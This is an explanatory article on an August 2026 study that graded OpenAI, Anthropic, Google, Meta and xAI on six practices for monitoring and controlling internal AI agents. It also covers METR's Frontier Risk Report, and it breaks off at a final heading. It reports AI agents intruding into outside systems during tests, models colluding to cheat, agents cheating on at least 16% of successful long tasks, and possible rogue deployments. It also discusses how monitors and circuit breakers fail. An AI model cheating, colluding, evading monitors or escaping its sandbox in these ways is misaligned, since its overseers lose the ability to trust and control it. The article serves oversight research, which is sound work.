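# Monitoring and Oversight Gaps at OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI: The August 2026 Study

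## What was the August 2026 study, and who carried it out?

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that writes safety standards for AI developers, graded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI on how well they monitor and restrain the AI systems they use inside their own businesses. Guidelight scored each company from 0 to 5 on six practices. No company scored above 3 on any practice, and a 3 means "substantial partial" implementation. The overall grades ranged from C+ to F.

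Guidelight used public information available up to 18 August 2026. A safeguard that a company had kept entirely private therefore could not raise its score, and much of the argument about what the grades mean depends on this limit.

In the weeks before the study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic followed, and Meta confirmed its own in early August, about two weeks before Guidelight stopped collecting evidence.

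Those disclosures are less closely linked to the grades than the timing suggests. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted by Xinhua, attributed the trouble to the deliberate removal of safety guardrails for testing, and took it as proof of how much guardrails matter. Guidelight, by contrast, was grading the guardrails themselves, as applied to the work that companies give their own AI systems.

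### What internal AI agents do

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a code editor, so it can carry out multi-step tasks as well as answer questions. An internal AI agent is one that a company uses for its own work. At an AI company, much of that work is writing software and running experiments on new models.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find out why a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, has slowed down. The agent reads the run's records, edits a configuration file, starts a small test job on the company's computers, reads the result and tries again. It may repeat this for hours without anyone following each step. It needs much the same access as the engineer to do this work, including access to the code, the computing cluster and perhaps the files that hold the model.

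That access is the main reason for a company to watch its agents well before any public release. A model can do a lot of internal work before customers use it, including work on the company's own defences. Adler raised this point in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in the spring of 2025, about a year before co-founding Guidelight, writing that AI companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on. A mistake in the code that restricts what agents may do can affect every later agent, unlike a mistake in a customer's spreadsheet.

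Outsiders also cannot make up for a company that does not monitor its internal agents. Customers, journalists and independent researchers find faults in public products, and some of them complain, but nobody outside the company encounters an internal agent unless it enters someone else's network. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of this summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Companies may have mixed motives for disclosure. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that a warning about an unreleased model's hacking skill "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

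The company itself may not notice either. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's models cheated together on a test of their cybersecurity abilities in the spring of 2026, and that staff did not find out for weeks. This happened in a test, where the whole point is to study how the models behave. Routine work, where people mostly care whether the task got done, seems unlikely to get closer attention without some system for monitoring it.

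The case for lighter safeguards on internal use covers only the risk that users will misuse the model. Many safeguards on public products exist to stop strangers from misusing them, and a company's own engineers are few, identifiable and under contract. Some research also requires a model without its usual refusals. But an agent given an innocent instruction can still do harm in carrying it out, and a trusted engineer's wide access makes that risk worse.

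Outsiders can't easily establish how often companies go without internal safeguards. In October, Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning are research fellows who have written with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have a better view than most outsiders. But their statement is about the industry in general and doesn't show which companies lack which safeguards.

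### Monitoring, oversight and control

Monitoring means seeing what an agent does, while oversight means being able to intervene by approving an action before it happens, stopping the agent, or reviewing its conduct afterwards and changing the rules. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a company can be fairly good at one and have little of the other.

The engineer's agent might try to free disk space by deleting a dataset that another team needs. Logging would record the command, and a monitor, which is software that reads the agent's activity and is often an AI model itself, might flag it as suspicious. But if the deletion takes two seconds and a person reads the flag the next morning, the dataset is already gone. To prevent this, the company needs a gate, which holds back a high-risk command until a check has approved it. If dozens of agents trigger flags at once, the company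 also needs a way to halt or restrict them together, and someone with the authority to use it.

Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026), which classifies the available controls on AI agents, draws roughly the same line between monitoring and intervention. It puts real-time monitoring under logging and lists the means of intervention separately: a kill switch for the agent, a human approval gate for sensitive actions, and "dual control" for high-risk categories. It links logging to the principles of accountability, safety and security, and the kill switch to safety and a "human-centered" principle.

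Companies can only intervene in problems they detect, so an emergency stop is of little use if nobody knows there is an emergency. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued that the companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind what the systems can do. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "monitors" its agents unless they also know how much misbehaviour the monitors catch.

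Guidelight uses the word "control" for measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it does not behave as intended. This differs from alignment, which is the attempt to build systems that do behave as intended. Control work plans for the possibility that alignment has failed, perhaps without anyone noticing. A company can build and test a gate or a monitor today, before researchers agree on how to tell whether a model is trustworthy, but a measure that works against this year's agents may not work against next year's.

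Two of the six practices in the study, logging and testing monitors, are forms of monitoring. The other four are forms of oversight, which means acting on what monitoring reveals: gated actions, emergency halts, outside review, and a containment plan for an AI system caught subverting control.

### Guidelight AI Standards

Page Hedley and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Guidelight and launched it on 19 May 2026. It began with published standards on two subjects, control and transparency. The August study was its first assessment of companies and graded them on six practices from the Control standard.

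Adler was a safety researcher at OpenAI before working independently on readiness for very capable AI. Frazier and Adler (2025), an episode of the legal publication Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, covers how the industry tests its models and what regulators should know about it. Guidelight's programme follows quite directly from what Adler was writing at the time. In a post from April 2025, Adler warned against relying on a "race to the top", the hope that companies will compete to be the safest, and called for minimum practices that would "lift up the floor". In another post, Adler argued for monitoring internal AI use. Publishing a standard and grading companies against it is one way to set such minimum practices, though a nonprofit can only embarrass companies that fall short.

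The argument has since gained some support. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. If companies can withdraw their own promises, there is some case for judging them by a standard they do not control.

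Guidelight wrote the standard, chose the six practices and gave the grades, so a reader who thinks the standard covers the wrong things will get little from the scores. Both founders once worked for one of the five companies. Guidelight has stated rules for its own funding, and Adler discloses equity in OpenAI. The equity would be a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors, though a former employee could just as easily lean the other way. Because the grades rely on public information, anyone who suspects bias can read the same documents and judge whether a score is reasonable.

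Some allowance should also be made for timing, because Guidelight's cut-off for evidence came exactly thirteen weeks after its launch. A large company that wanted to publish something in response to the new standard would have had to draft it, clear it with its lawyers and release it within that time.

### How the press worded the result

TechCrunch covered the study under the headline "Frontier AI labs still won't say how they'd contain a rogue model", which Modern Action (2026), a site that helps Americans write to their representatives, listed on 22 August. "Frontier labs" are the companies that build the most capable models, and a "rogue model" is one that acts against its developer's intentions. The headline is about disclosure, which is what Guidelight measured, but it covers only one of the six practices, the containment plan. "Won't say" also implies a refusal, though a company may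 have published no plan because it has none or never thought of publishing one.

Guidelight found that no company has publicly shown full implementation of any of the six practices. This does not support the much stronger claim that these companies cannot yet control their AI systems. A company might score badly because its complete containment plan is unpublished. It might also lack a plan and never have needed one, because its present agents are not capable of much harm. A company with perfect marks would have shown that it had the recommended measures in place, but a sufficiently capable system might still defeat them.

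Two other reports from the same summer are easy to confuse with this one. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) appeared on 5 August, before Guidelight had finished gathering evidence, and covered work by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute tested seven models and catalogued 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of the tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua. The testers deliberately made conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off, and found no evidence of real-world harm. These results are evidence of how models behave with few restraints, whereas Guidelight graded the restraints and did not test any models.

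The other is the Future of Life Institute's July report, the latest edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic received the best overall grade, also a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and xAI was among the companies that failed, as Axios reported. The index also covers companies that Guidelight left out, including DeepSeek and Mistral, and broad safety commitments such as promises to pause development. Its grades reflect a company's overall safety record, whereas Guidelight's cover six ways of keeping watch over the AI that a company uses internally.

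## Which six practices did the study grade?

On each of the six practices, the five companies' average fell below 2 out of 5, the score for "limited partial" implementation.

| Practice | What Guidelight asks of a company | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record what internal agents do and scan the records for misbehaviour | 1.8 |
| Monitor efficacy | Test how much misbehaviour its monitors catch | about 1.6 |
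| Gated actions | Hold back high-risk actions until a check has approved them | 1.6 |
| Circuit-breaking | Halt or restrict AI activity after a surge of flags | 1.6 |
| Third-party review | Let an outside body examine its controls | 1.8 |
| Containment plan | Decide in advance how to restrict or shut down an AI system caught trying to subvert control | 1.2 |

Most of these ideas are older than AI agents. CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares control to how organisations protect themselves against untrustworthy employees. Such checks can be routine. A bank, for example, counts the till every evening even when it doesn't suspect the cashier. Control also borrows many of its tools from ordinary cybersecurity. The main difference is that the immediate source of the threat is the agent, which the company itself has let in and given access.

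Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test job. The job can't download a piece of software because a network setting blocks outside traffic, so the agent asks to loosen the setting. The request may be sensible, but loosening the setting may also expose the company's computing cluster to the internet, and the agent could do it in under a second.

### Logging

A useful record of this episode would include the engineer's original instruction, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran, and the old and new values of the setting. Without the instruction, a reviewer can see that the agent opened the network but can't tell whether somebody told it to.

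Logging helps companies notice misbehaviour and reconstruct incidents afterwards. In the summer of 2026, researchers from Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They went through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. OpenAI could supply that data only because it had kept the records.

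Full implementation would mean recording nearly everything internal agents do, including in the custom set-ups engineers build on their own machines, and scanning it soon enough to be useful. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, reports that OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic in March 2026. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. That would be roughly 1,000 sessions in every million, and agents may behave differently in them because the engineers aren't using the company's standard tools.

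Governments have begun to ask for much the same thing. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* requires public agencies to continuously monitor each agent and its interactions with its environment, and to monitor the system as a whole.

Storing the records takes few resources compared with reading them. OpenAI's monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort, so scanning tied up computing power that researchers could have used for experiments. Logging also lets the agent carry on with its task, so researchers have less reason to resist it than any measure that interrupts them.

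### Monitor efficacy

A monitor that reads every session may still miss most of the misbehaviour in them. The company can't tell whether this is happening by counting alerts, so Guidelight asks for tests.

If a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a month and 100 of these contain misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions would raise 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alert, staff would need about 840 hours to check them all, or a month's work for five people.

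If the company logs only 80% of sessions, and misbehaviour is equally common in logged and unlogged sessions, then 80 of the 100 bad sessions reach the monitor and it catches 72. The company now misses 28 bad sessions instead of 10, although the monitor still catches 90% of those it checks.

One bad session in 10,000 is not an absurdly low rate to assume for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of sessions in five months, and many of those came from the company's own testing. Minor misbehaviour was more common.

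The company in the example knows how many alerts it received and how many its staff confirmed, but not that there were 100 bad sessions in total. Its 90 confirmed cases could be 90% of 100 bad sessions or 9% of 1,000. To find out which, it has to run the monitor on sessions where it already knows whether misbehaviour occurred. If it stages 200 sessions with misbehaviour and the monitor catches 180, the catch rate is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. With 20 staged sessions, the margin would be about 13 points either way, which is too wide to be of much use.

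Staged cases also have to resemble real ones. OpenAI tested its monitor on an agent's attempts to sabotage the company's code, and the monitor caught them all, but OpenAI called the test "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways". The company also said it couldn't confidently quantify how much the monitor missed in real traffic without further tests. It did report that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the cases employees notice are probably the obvious ones.

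A company that fully implemented this practice would know its monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate on realistic cases, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the monitor or the agents. The tests take up researchers' time, but false alarms are the larger drawback. People start to bypass a tool that keeps interrupting them for no reason, so OpenAI chose to let its automated code reviewer miss more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, miclchen reports.

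The same trade-off could apply to the monitor in the example. A stricter threshold might cut false flags from 1% of harmless sessions to 0.1%, leaving staff about 1,000 false alerts to read. If it also lowered the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the company would miss 30 bad sessions a month instead of 10. That might be acceptable if those sessions involved untidy code, but terrible if they involved stolen model files. Without tests, a company has to choose a threshold without knowing how it affects false flags or missed sessions.

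### Gated actions

With a gate in place, an automatic rule could decide the simplest version of the agent's request, such as opening a connection to one known address for an hour. A request to open the cluster to all outside traffic should go to a security engineer, preferably not the engineer who set the task and wants it finished.

Gates guard against harm that a company can't undo, such as losing a dataset or sending a model's files to an outsider. To implement them fully, a company would keep a written list of high-risk actions and put a technical block on each one. Instructing the agent to ask first would not be enough, because the control has to work even when the agent doesn't behave as intended.

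In March 2026, OpenAI was still planning checks of this kind, with priority for cases "where a single step can cause irreversible harm". Anthropic's risk reports describe review of code changes, which can serve as a gate for one kind of action if nobody can deploy the code before the review is complete. Anthropic reviews security-relevant code more systematically than other code. However, a change to a live network setting may involve no new code, and would then need its own gate.

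The main argument against strict gates is delay. If a company's agents make 2,000 gated requests a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is more than twelve full-time reviewers can do. If each answer takes twenty minutes, a task with six gated steps takes two hours longer, and a request made at midnight may wait until morning. Much of an agent's value comes from being able to work for hours without help, and gates reduce that value.

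Busy reviewers may also stop reading. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells tools for assessing AI systems, advises organisations to track how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who almost never refuses may be rubber-stamping, and one who approves very quickly may be trusting the agent without checking. But both patterns can also occur when most of the agent's requests are reasonable. A company could test whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting a few requests that they should refuse.

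These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the list of gated actions short. If only one in a hundred of those 2,000 daily requests concerns something irreversible, people can read those 20 in an hour and leave the rest to software. The objection about delay is then much weaker. Drawing up the list is harder, because someone has to decide beforehand which actions the company could not reverse.

### Circuit-breaking

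Suppose forty agents, working on unrelated tasks, all ask to loosen the same network setting within ten minutes. Each request looks reasonable by itself, and several reviewers might each approve one before anyone noticed the rest. The cause may be ordinary, such as a broken download server that made every job fail at once. But agents that run on the same model can also share a fault, and may all respond badly to the same obstacle.

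Circuit-breaking is meant for situations like this, where trouble spreads faster than people can handle it case by case. It is named after the switch that cuts the current in an overloaded electrical circuit. In the example, the surge of flags would suspend every agent's permission to change network settings and alert a staff member on duty, while the agents' other work continued. If the flags kept coming, the company would pause the agents entirely. Full implementation would require thresholds set in advance, a halt that takes effect without a meeting, and a clear rule about who may restart the agents.

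Stanford Law School's list of controls includes a milder measure, the rate limit, which caps how much an agent may do in a given period whether or not anything looks wrong. It would slow the forty agents but not stop them.

The threshold is hard to set because the monitor's false alarms also count toward it. The monitor in the earlier example raises about 10,000 false alerts a month, or 14 an hour. If these arrive at random around the clock, a breaker that trips at 20 alerts an hour will trip by chance more than once a day, while one that trips at 30 will do so about once a year. But the higher setting would usually miss a real incident that added only ten alerts in an hour.

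Each false trip stops a lot of harmless work and may ruin an experiment that has run for days. Staff who have lost work several times will press for a higher threshold or for exemptions. A company therefore needs a reasonably precise monitor before it can use a sensitive breaker. It can also limit the disruption from a mistake by restricting one kind of action first, as with the network settings.

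### Third-party review

Guidelight asks for an outside body to examine a company's safeguards, since the practices described so far could exist on paper and still work badly. A company has reasons to think well of its own safeguards, and the staff who built them may not be the best people to find the flaws.

An outside reviewer might ask for records of last month's requests to change security settings, count how many the company approved, check who approved them and how quickly, and then submit a staged request to test the approval process. The reviewer would need information the company doesn't publish. For full implementation, the review would also have to cover all the controls, happen regularly, and leave the reviewer free to report unfavorable findings.

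Companies already let outsiders test their models, which is a different exercise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. Such tests can show that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not whether anyone at the company would notice if it did so.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it had, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and the checks on the results. The list is sensible for tests of models, but a review of controls would need a similar one covering which agents the reviewer looked at, what share of their activity the company logs, and how the reviewer tested the monitors.

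Another problem arises when companies choose and pay their own reviewers. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, examined Google DeepMind in 2026 without pay, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested that larger-scale audits could use pooled industry money, or follow a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". He cited financial auditing as a warning of what happens when a field drifts towards taking auditees' money and applying weak standards.

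The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. A narrow review with a flattering summary might well leave the public worse informed than no review would.

Outside review adds little to researchers' daily work. Most of the work falls on the staff who prepare documents and answer questions. The review also puts the company's secrets at risk, because a reviewer who can see the controls can also see valuable code. A secure enclave, a closed computing environment where outsiders can examine material but not take it away, can reduce that risk.

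### Containment plan

A containment plan sets out in advance how a company will decide whether to keep using an AI system that misbehaves. The company would need one if, for example, the security engineer refused to loosen the setting and the logs then showed that the agent had tried to disable the gate. Cobo, which sells a digital wallet for AI agents, summarises such a plan as the concrete measures a developer should take, including when to cut a system's access and when to shut it down.

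The plan should name the person who decides. That might be the head of security on duty, or a deputy on nights and holidays, with authority to act before consulting the team whose deadline depends on the agent. The first steps could be to withdraw the agent's access, pause other agents that run on the same model, and preserve the records. Someone would then have to establish whether the attempt was a one-off or something the model does repeatedly, and the plan should state what evidence would be needed to put the model back into use.

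Without a plan, people have to work all this out in the middle of an incident, with incomplete information and strong reasons to hope that nothing serious has happened. They may also find that the company depends on the system they want to switch off. If its engineers use the same model to investigate incidents, they need another way to do that work, arranged in advance.

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already plan for accidents in this way. The US Federal Select Agent Program's *Incident Response Plan* tells them to identify the cause of an incident, act immediately to keep the risk from spreading, and change their procedures to prevent a recurrence. It separates primary, secondary and facility containment, so a laboratory has further barriers to consider if the innermost one fails. An AI company could define similar containment levels for the single agent, the model and the computing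 cluster.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) found no public control plan at either Anthropic or OpenAI, though both had made conditional promises. Anthropic, for example, had promised that once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers, it would write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Such a promise is of little help to someone who has to decide immediately whether to cut off an agent.

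A containment plan places almost no burden on researchers until the company uses it, apart from an occasional drill. Carrying it out can be very disruptive, since they may lose a model that many projects rely on. OpenAI accepted some disruption of this kind in August 2026, when it halted some "internal activities" involving a new model amid fears about the cyber threat the model might pose, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman. Containment planning is perhaps the least burdensome of the six practices to adopt, yet it has the lowest average score, so the burden on researchers can't be the main reason for the low score.

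### Detection, prevention and response

Logging and monitor efficacy, the two forms of monitoring, concern detection. Gated actions prevent harm by stopping a harmful step before the agent takes it. Circuit-breaking and the containment plan are responses that limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Third-party review can cover any of these practices.

Guidelight scored detection slightly higher than prevention and response. The two detection practices average about 1.7, gated actions 1.6, and the two response practices 1.4. With only five companies, one extra point for a single company raises a practice's average by 0.2, which is the entire gap between logging and gated actions. Only the containment plan clearly differs from the other practices, with a total score three points below logging's. Detection's lead over response is therefore better supported than its lead over prevention,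 though detection also scores poorly.

Even good detection may come too late. OpenAI said in March that its monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent opened the network five minutes into a two-hour session, the review could come almost two and a half hours later, and a person would still have to read the alert. This is quick for ordinary auditing but slow for monitoring an agent that can act every few seconds.

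The summer's incidents lasted much longer than that. OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks, to look through them. The investigators used AI models to help with the analysis, but the models repeatedly left out evidence and made errors, which made it hard to hand the reading over to software.

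Faster readers would solve only part of this. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a paper on the difference between oversight and control, argues that real-time human supervision is often infeasible. It uses a military model of decision-making in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts, and holds that nearly all the complexity is in orienting, or making sense of the situation. The engineer can read the alert about the network setting in seconds, but needs far longer to work out what the agent was trying to do, whether the change was dangerous and what else depends on it.

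This matters most when the company can't reverse the action. If an agent writes poor code, a review the next morning is soon enough, and a check beforehand would only slow the work. But a review even one minute after an agent sends the model's files to an outside address is too late, and only a check beforehand would have helped. A company that relies on detection in both cases is in effect assuming that its agents will make only mistakes it can reverse.

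## What evidence did the study use, and how did it grade it?

Guidelight graded the five companies using only documents that were public by 18 August 2026. Gates and emergency halts are internal to a company, so the scorers had to infer from these documents whether a company had them. Some of the documents come from the companies, such as safety policies, risk reports and accounts of incidents, and a few come from outside researchers. They differ a lot in how strong they are as evidence.

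### From documents to letter grades

Two members of Guidelight's staff independently scored each of the five companies on six practices, and a third person helped settle their disagreements, giving 30 final scores. Having two scorers is a good way to catch slips, such as a paragraph about logging that one of them missed in a long report, but it is less effective against shared assumptions. Both scorers work for the organisation that wrote the standard, and they may interpret its vague parts in the same way without noticing.

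Axios reported that seven outside reviewers assigned the grades for the Future of Life Institute's July index, across 37 indicators in six categories. Using outside reviewers makes the result depend less on one organisation's reading of its own criteria. But they had to judge a company's whole safety record, and someone covering 37 indicators is unlikely to read about logging as closely as someone covering six practices.

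Guidelight also invited the companies to correct errors or disclose more. A company has good reason to point out a published safeguard that a scorer overlooked, but it will probably keep quiet if its score is too high. Corrections should therefore raise scores, if they change them at all. They also depend on the companies replying. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, including xAI, did not respond to the institute's survey.

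Each practice gets a score from 0 to 5 based on the public record. Guidelight calls a 2 "limited partial" and a 3 "substantial partial" implementation. No company scored above 3 on any practice. The line between 2 and 3 is probably the hardest to draw consistently. If a company records nearly all of its agents' coding sessions but publishes nothing about agents that do other work, one reasonable scorer might call that substantial and another limited.

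The six practices carry equal weight, so an extra point on any of them raises a company's overall average by a sixth of a point. Equal weighting is easy to defend, because nobody has good data on how much harm each practice prevents, and any other weighting would start an argument about who chose it. But an average treats each practice as useful on its own, and several work only in combination. A company that scored 3 for circuit-breaking and 0 for logging would have the same total for those two practices as a company with the scores reversed, even though the first company's circuit breaker would have few flags to count and might never trip.

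Guidelight then converts the averages into letters. The grades fit the US grade-point scale, which the Future of Life Institute uses for its index and on which an A is worth 4.0, a B+ 3.3, a C+ 2.3 and an F zero. A company would reach a C+ with 14 of the 30 points. Guidelight cannot be using the percentage boundaries common in American schools, where a C+ takes about 77%, because no score was above 3. No company could therefore have earned more than 60% of the available points, which would be a D-minus at best.

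Guidelight's exact boundaries may differ slightly from these, but any boundaries that turn such scores into a C+ are lenient. On the grade-point scale, a company that scored 3 on every practice would receive a B without having shown full implementation of any of them. Readers who interpret the C+ as a school grade will probably think better of the top company than its scores justify.

### Plans, descriptions and incidents

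A company's statement that it intends to build a safeguard is the weakest evidence that it exists. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI was planning checks on steps that could cause irreversible harm. Guidelight scores implementation, and such a plan mainly shows that the company saw the need but had not finished the work. The containment plan is an exception because a written plan is most of what Guidelight asks for in that case.

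It seems wiser to give companies credit for their plans only after they act on them, because the Future of Life Institute found in July that the largest companies had been weakening earlier commitments. Companies do sometimes act quickly, though. Anthropic committed in September to stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Both steps came after Guidelight's cut-off, so neither could affect the August grades, but a scorer who had given Anthropic credit for such plans in advance would have been right.

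A company's description of what it does now is better evidence. Its own employees can tell whether the description is true, and a false one could embarrass the company badly after the next incident. Descriptions can also be specific. For example, OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. A specific figure may still cover less than it seems to, and this one doesn't show how closely OpenAI monitors agents that do other work.

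Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify companies' safety claims at all. Cotra argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

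This objection is strongest against claims that a model is safe. Claims about safeguards are easier to check, at least in principle. Whether a company kept a record of its agents' commands last month, for example, has a definite answer, even if only the company can look it up. A published list of practices also provides some of the structure that Cotra finds missing, since every company is assessed on the same questions. Cotra's doubts still apply to the harder question of how well a monitor would catch an agent more capable than any now in use.

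Real incidents show how safeguards performed outside arranged demonstrations. For example, OpenAI's models operated on the internet unchecked for four days, and outsiders can learn something from this about how quickly OpenAI detects problems that they couldn't learn from a policy document. But this evidence is biased. A safeguard that works may leave no public trace, and the public hears only about failures that a company noticed and chose to disclose. Freedman and Hadfield made the latter complaint about this summer's cases.

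Guidelight has no separate score for incidents, so an incident can affect a grade only through what it reveals about one of the six practices. This limit is sensible because if every disclosed incident lowered a company's grade, the company could improve its grade by looking less carefully or publishing less. The limit also means scorers have to consider where an incident took place, since the intrusions during cybersecurity tests are weak evidence about the controls on an agent doing routine work.

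The best evidence comes from outsiders who have had access inside a company, because they can compare its account with its actual systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on a report that Anthropic had written for internal use, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Expert readers can find gaps in a company's argument this way, but they would have had little chance of discovering a wrong figure for how much agent activity Anthropic logs, if the report had contained one. The review is perhaps best treated as a company's own account with expert criticism added.

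### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, coincidentally the day Guidelight launched. The report was the most important outside source on internal agents available before the cut-off. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

METR had set out the idea six months earlier in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It wanted to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Most risk assessments examine a single model when it is publicly released. That is a poor fit for internal agents, because they may run for months on a model before its release, or on one that the company never releases.

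The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They also gave METR unpublished information, including how they use agents internally, how they monitor them, and some incidents of misbehaviour. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside the company to test its monitoring. METR considered only agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company, and divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

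To assess means, or what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information about their agents' work. One challenge was to break into METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the exercise, describes a large gap between kinds of task. Where progress is easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities or making a program run faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. On one benchmark they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do, all of which an agent would need to evade a company's security staff for long.

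METR studied motive mainly through incidents, which it collected from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded the user's intentions and on what the agent had done to avoid detection. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendency to misbehave, because in both cases the model may be responding to the artificial situation.

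Agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or to appear to have finished them. On the longest tasks, METR disqualified at least 16% of apparently successful runs because the agent had cheated.

The figure is the share of successes that involved cheating, not the rate at which agents cheat. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at very hard tasks, solve 84 honestly and reach an apparent success by cheating in another 16. Cheating then accounts for 16% of the successes but only 1.6% of the attempts. Harder tasks produce fewer honest successes, so the same number of cheats makes up a larger share. The figure excludes failed attempts to cheat and any cheating that METR missed, hence "at least". The 16% is a concern for companies that judge an agent by whether the task got done, because they are inclined to accept apparent successes.

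This still falls short of a motive for serious harm. METR had a lot of evidence that agents would break rules to complete a task, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

To assess opportunity, METR asked whether the companies' safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. It found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely to work. The companies' information about how they build their models supported this by showing that the most capable ones cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also tested models on four benchmarks with the reasoning switched off and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be.

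Part of the case depends on the companies' statement to METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the reasoning might be easy to follow without reflecting what the model was doing. Even with this much access, METR had to accept some company statements that it couldn't fully test. METR also found that the monitoring in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be defeated.

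METR concluded overall that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

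An agent that started a few extra agents to help with a difficult task, without permission and without anyone noticing, might already meet the definition of a "minimal" deployment, even if it had no wider aim. The evidence that agents break rules in pursuit of a task makes such a case believable. A large and lasting deployment would require the stealth and judgement that METR found lacking.

The reassuring half of the conclusion assumes that the company is already investigating or has already decided to prioritize the shutdown, and somebody has to notice a problem before either can happen. A company without a published containment plan could presumably still shut down a small group of agents if it tried hard enough, but the low scores for logging and monitor efficacy give reason to worry that it would be slow to start.

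METR's report also covers only February and March 2026, so its evidence was about five months old when Guidelight stopped collecting. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", so its judgement of what agents could not do in the spring is weaker evidence about August. Its findings on the companies' monitoring may also be out of date, since the companies may have fixed weaknesses they learned of.

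### What the companies could hold back

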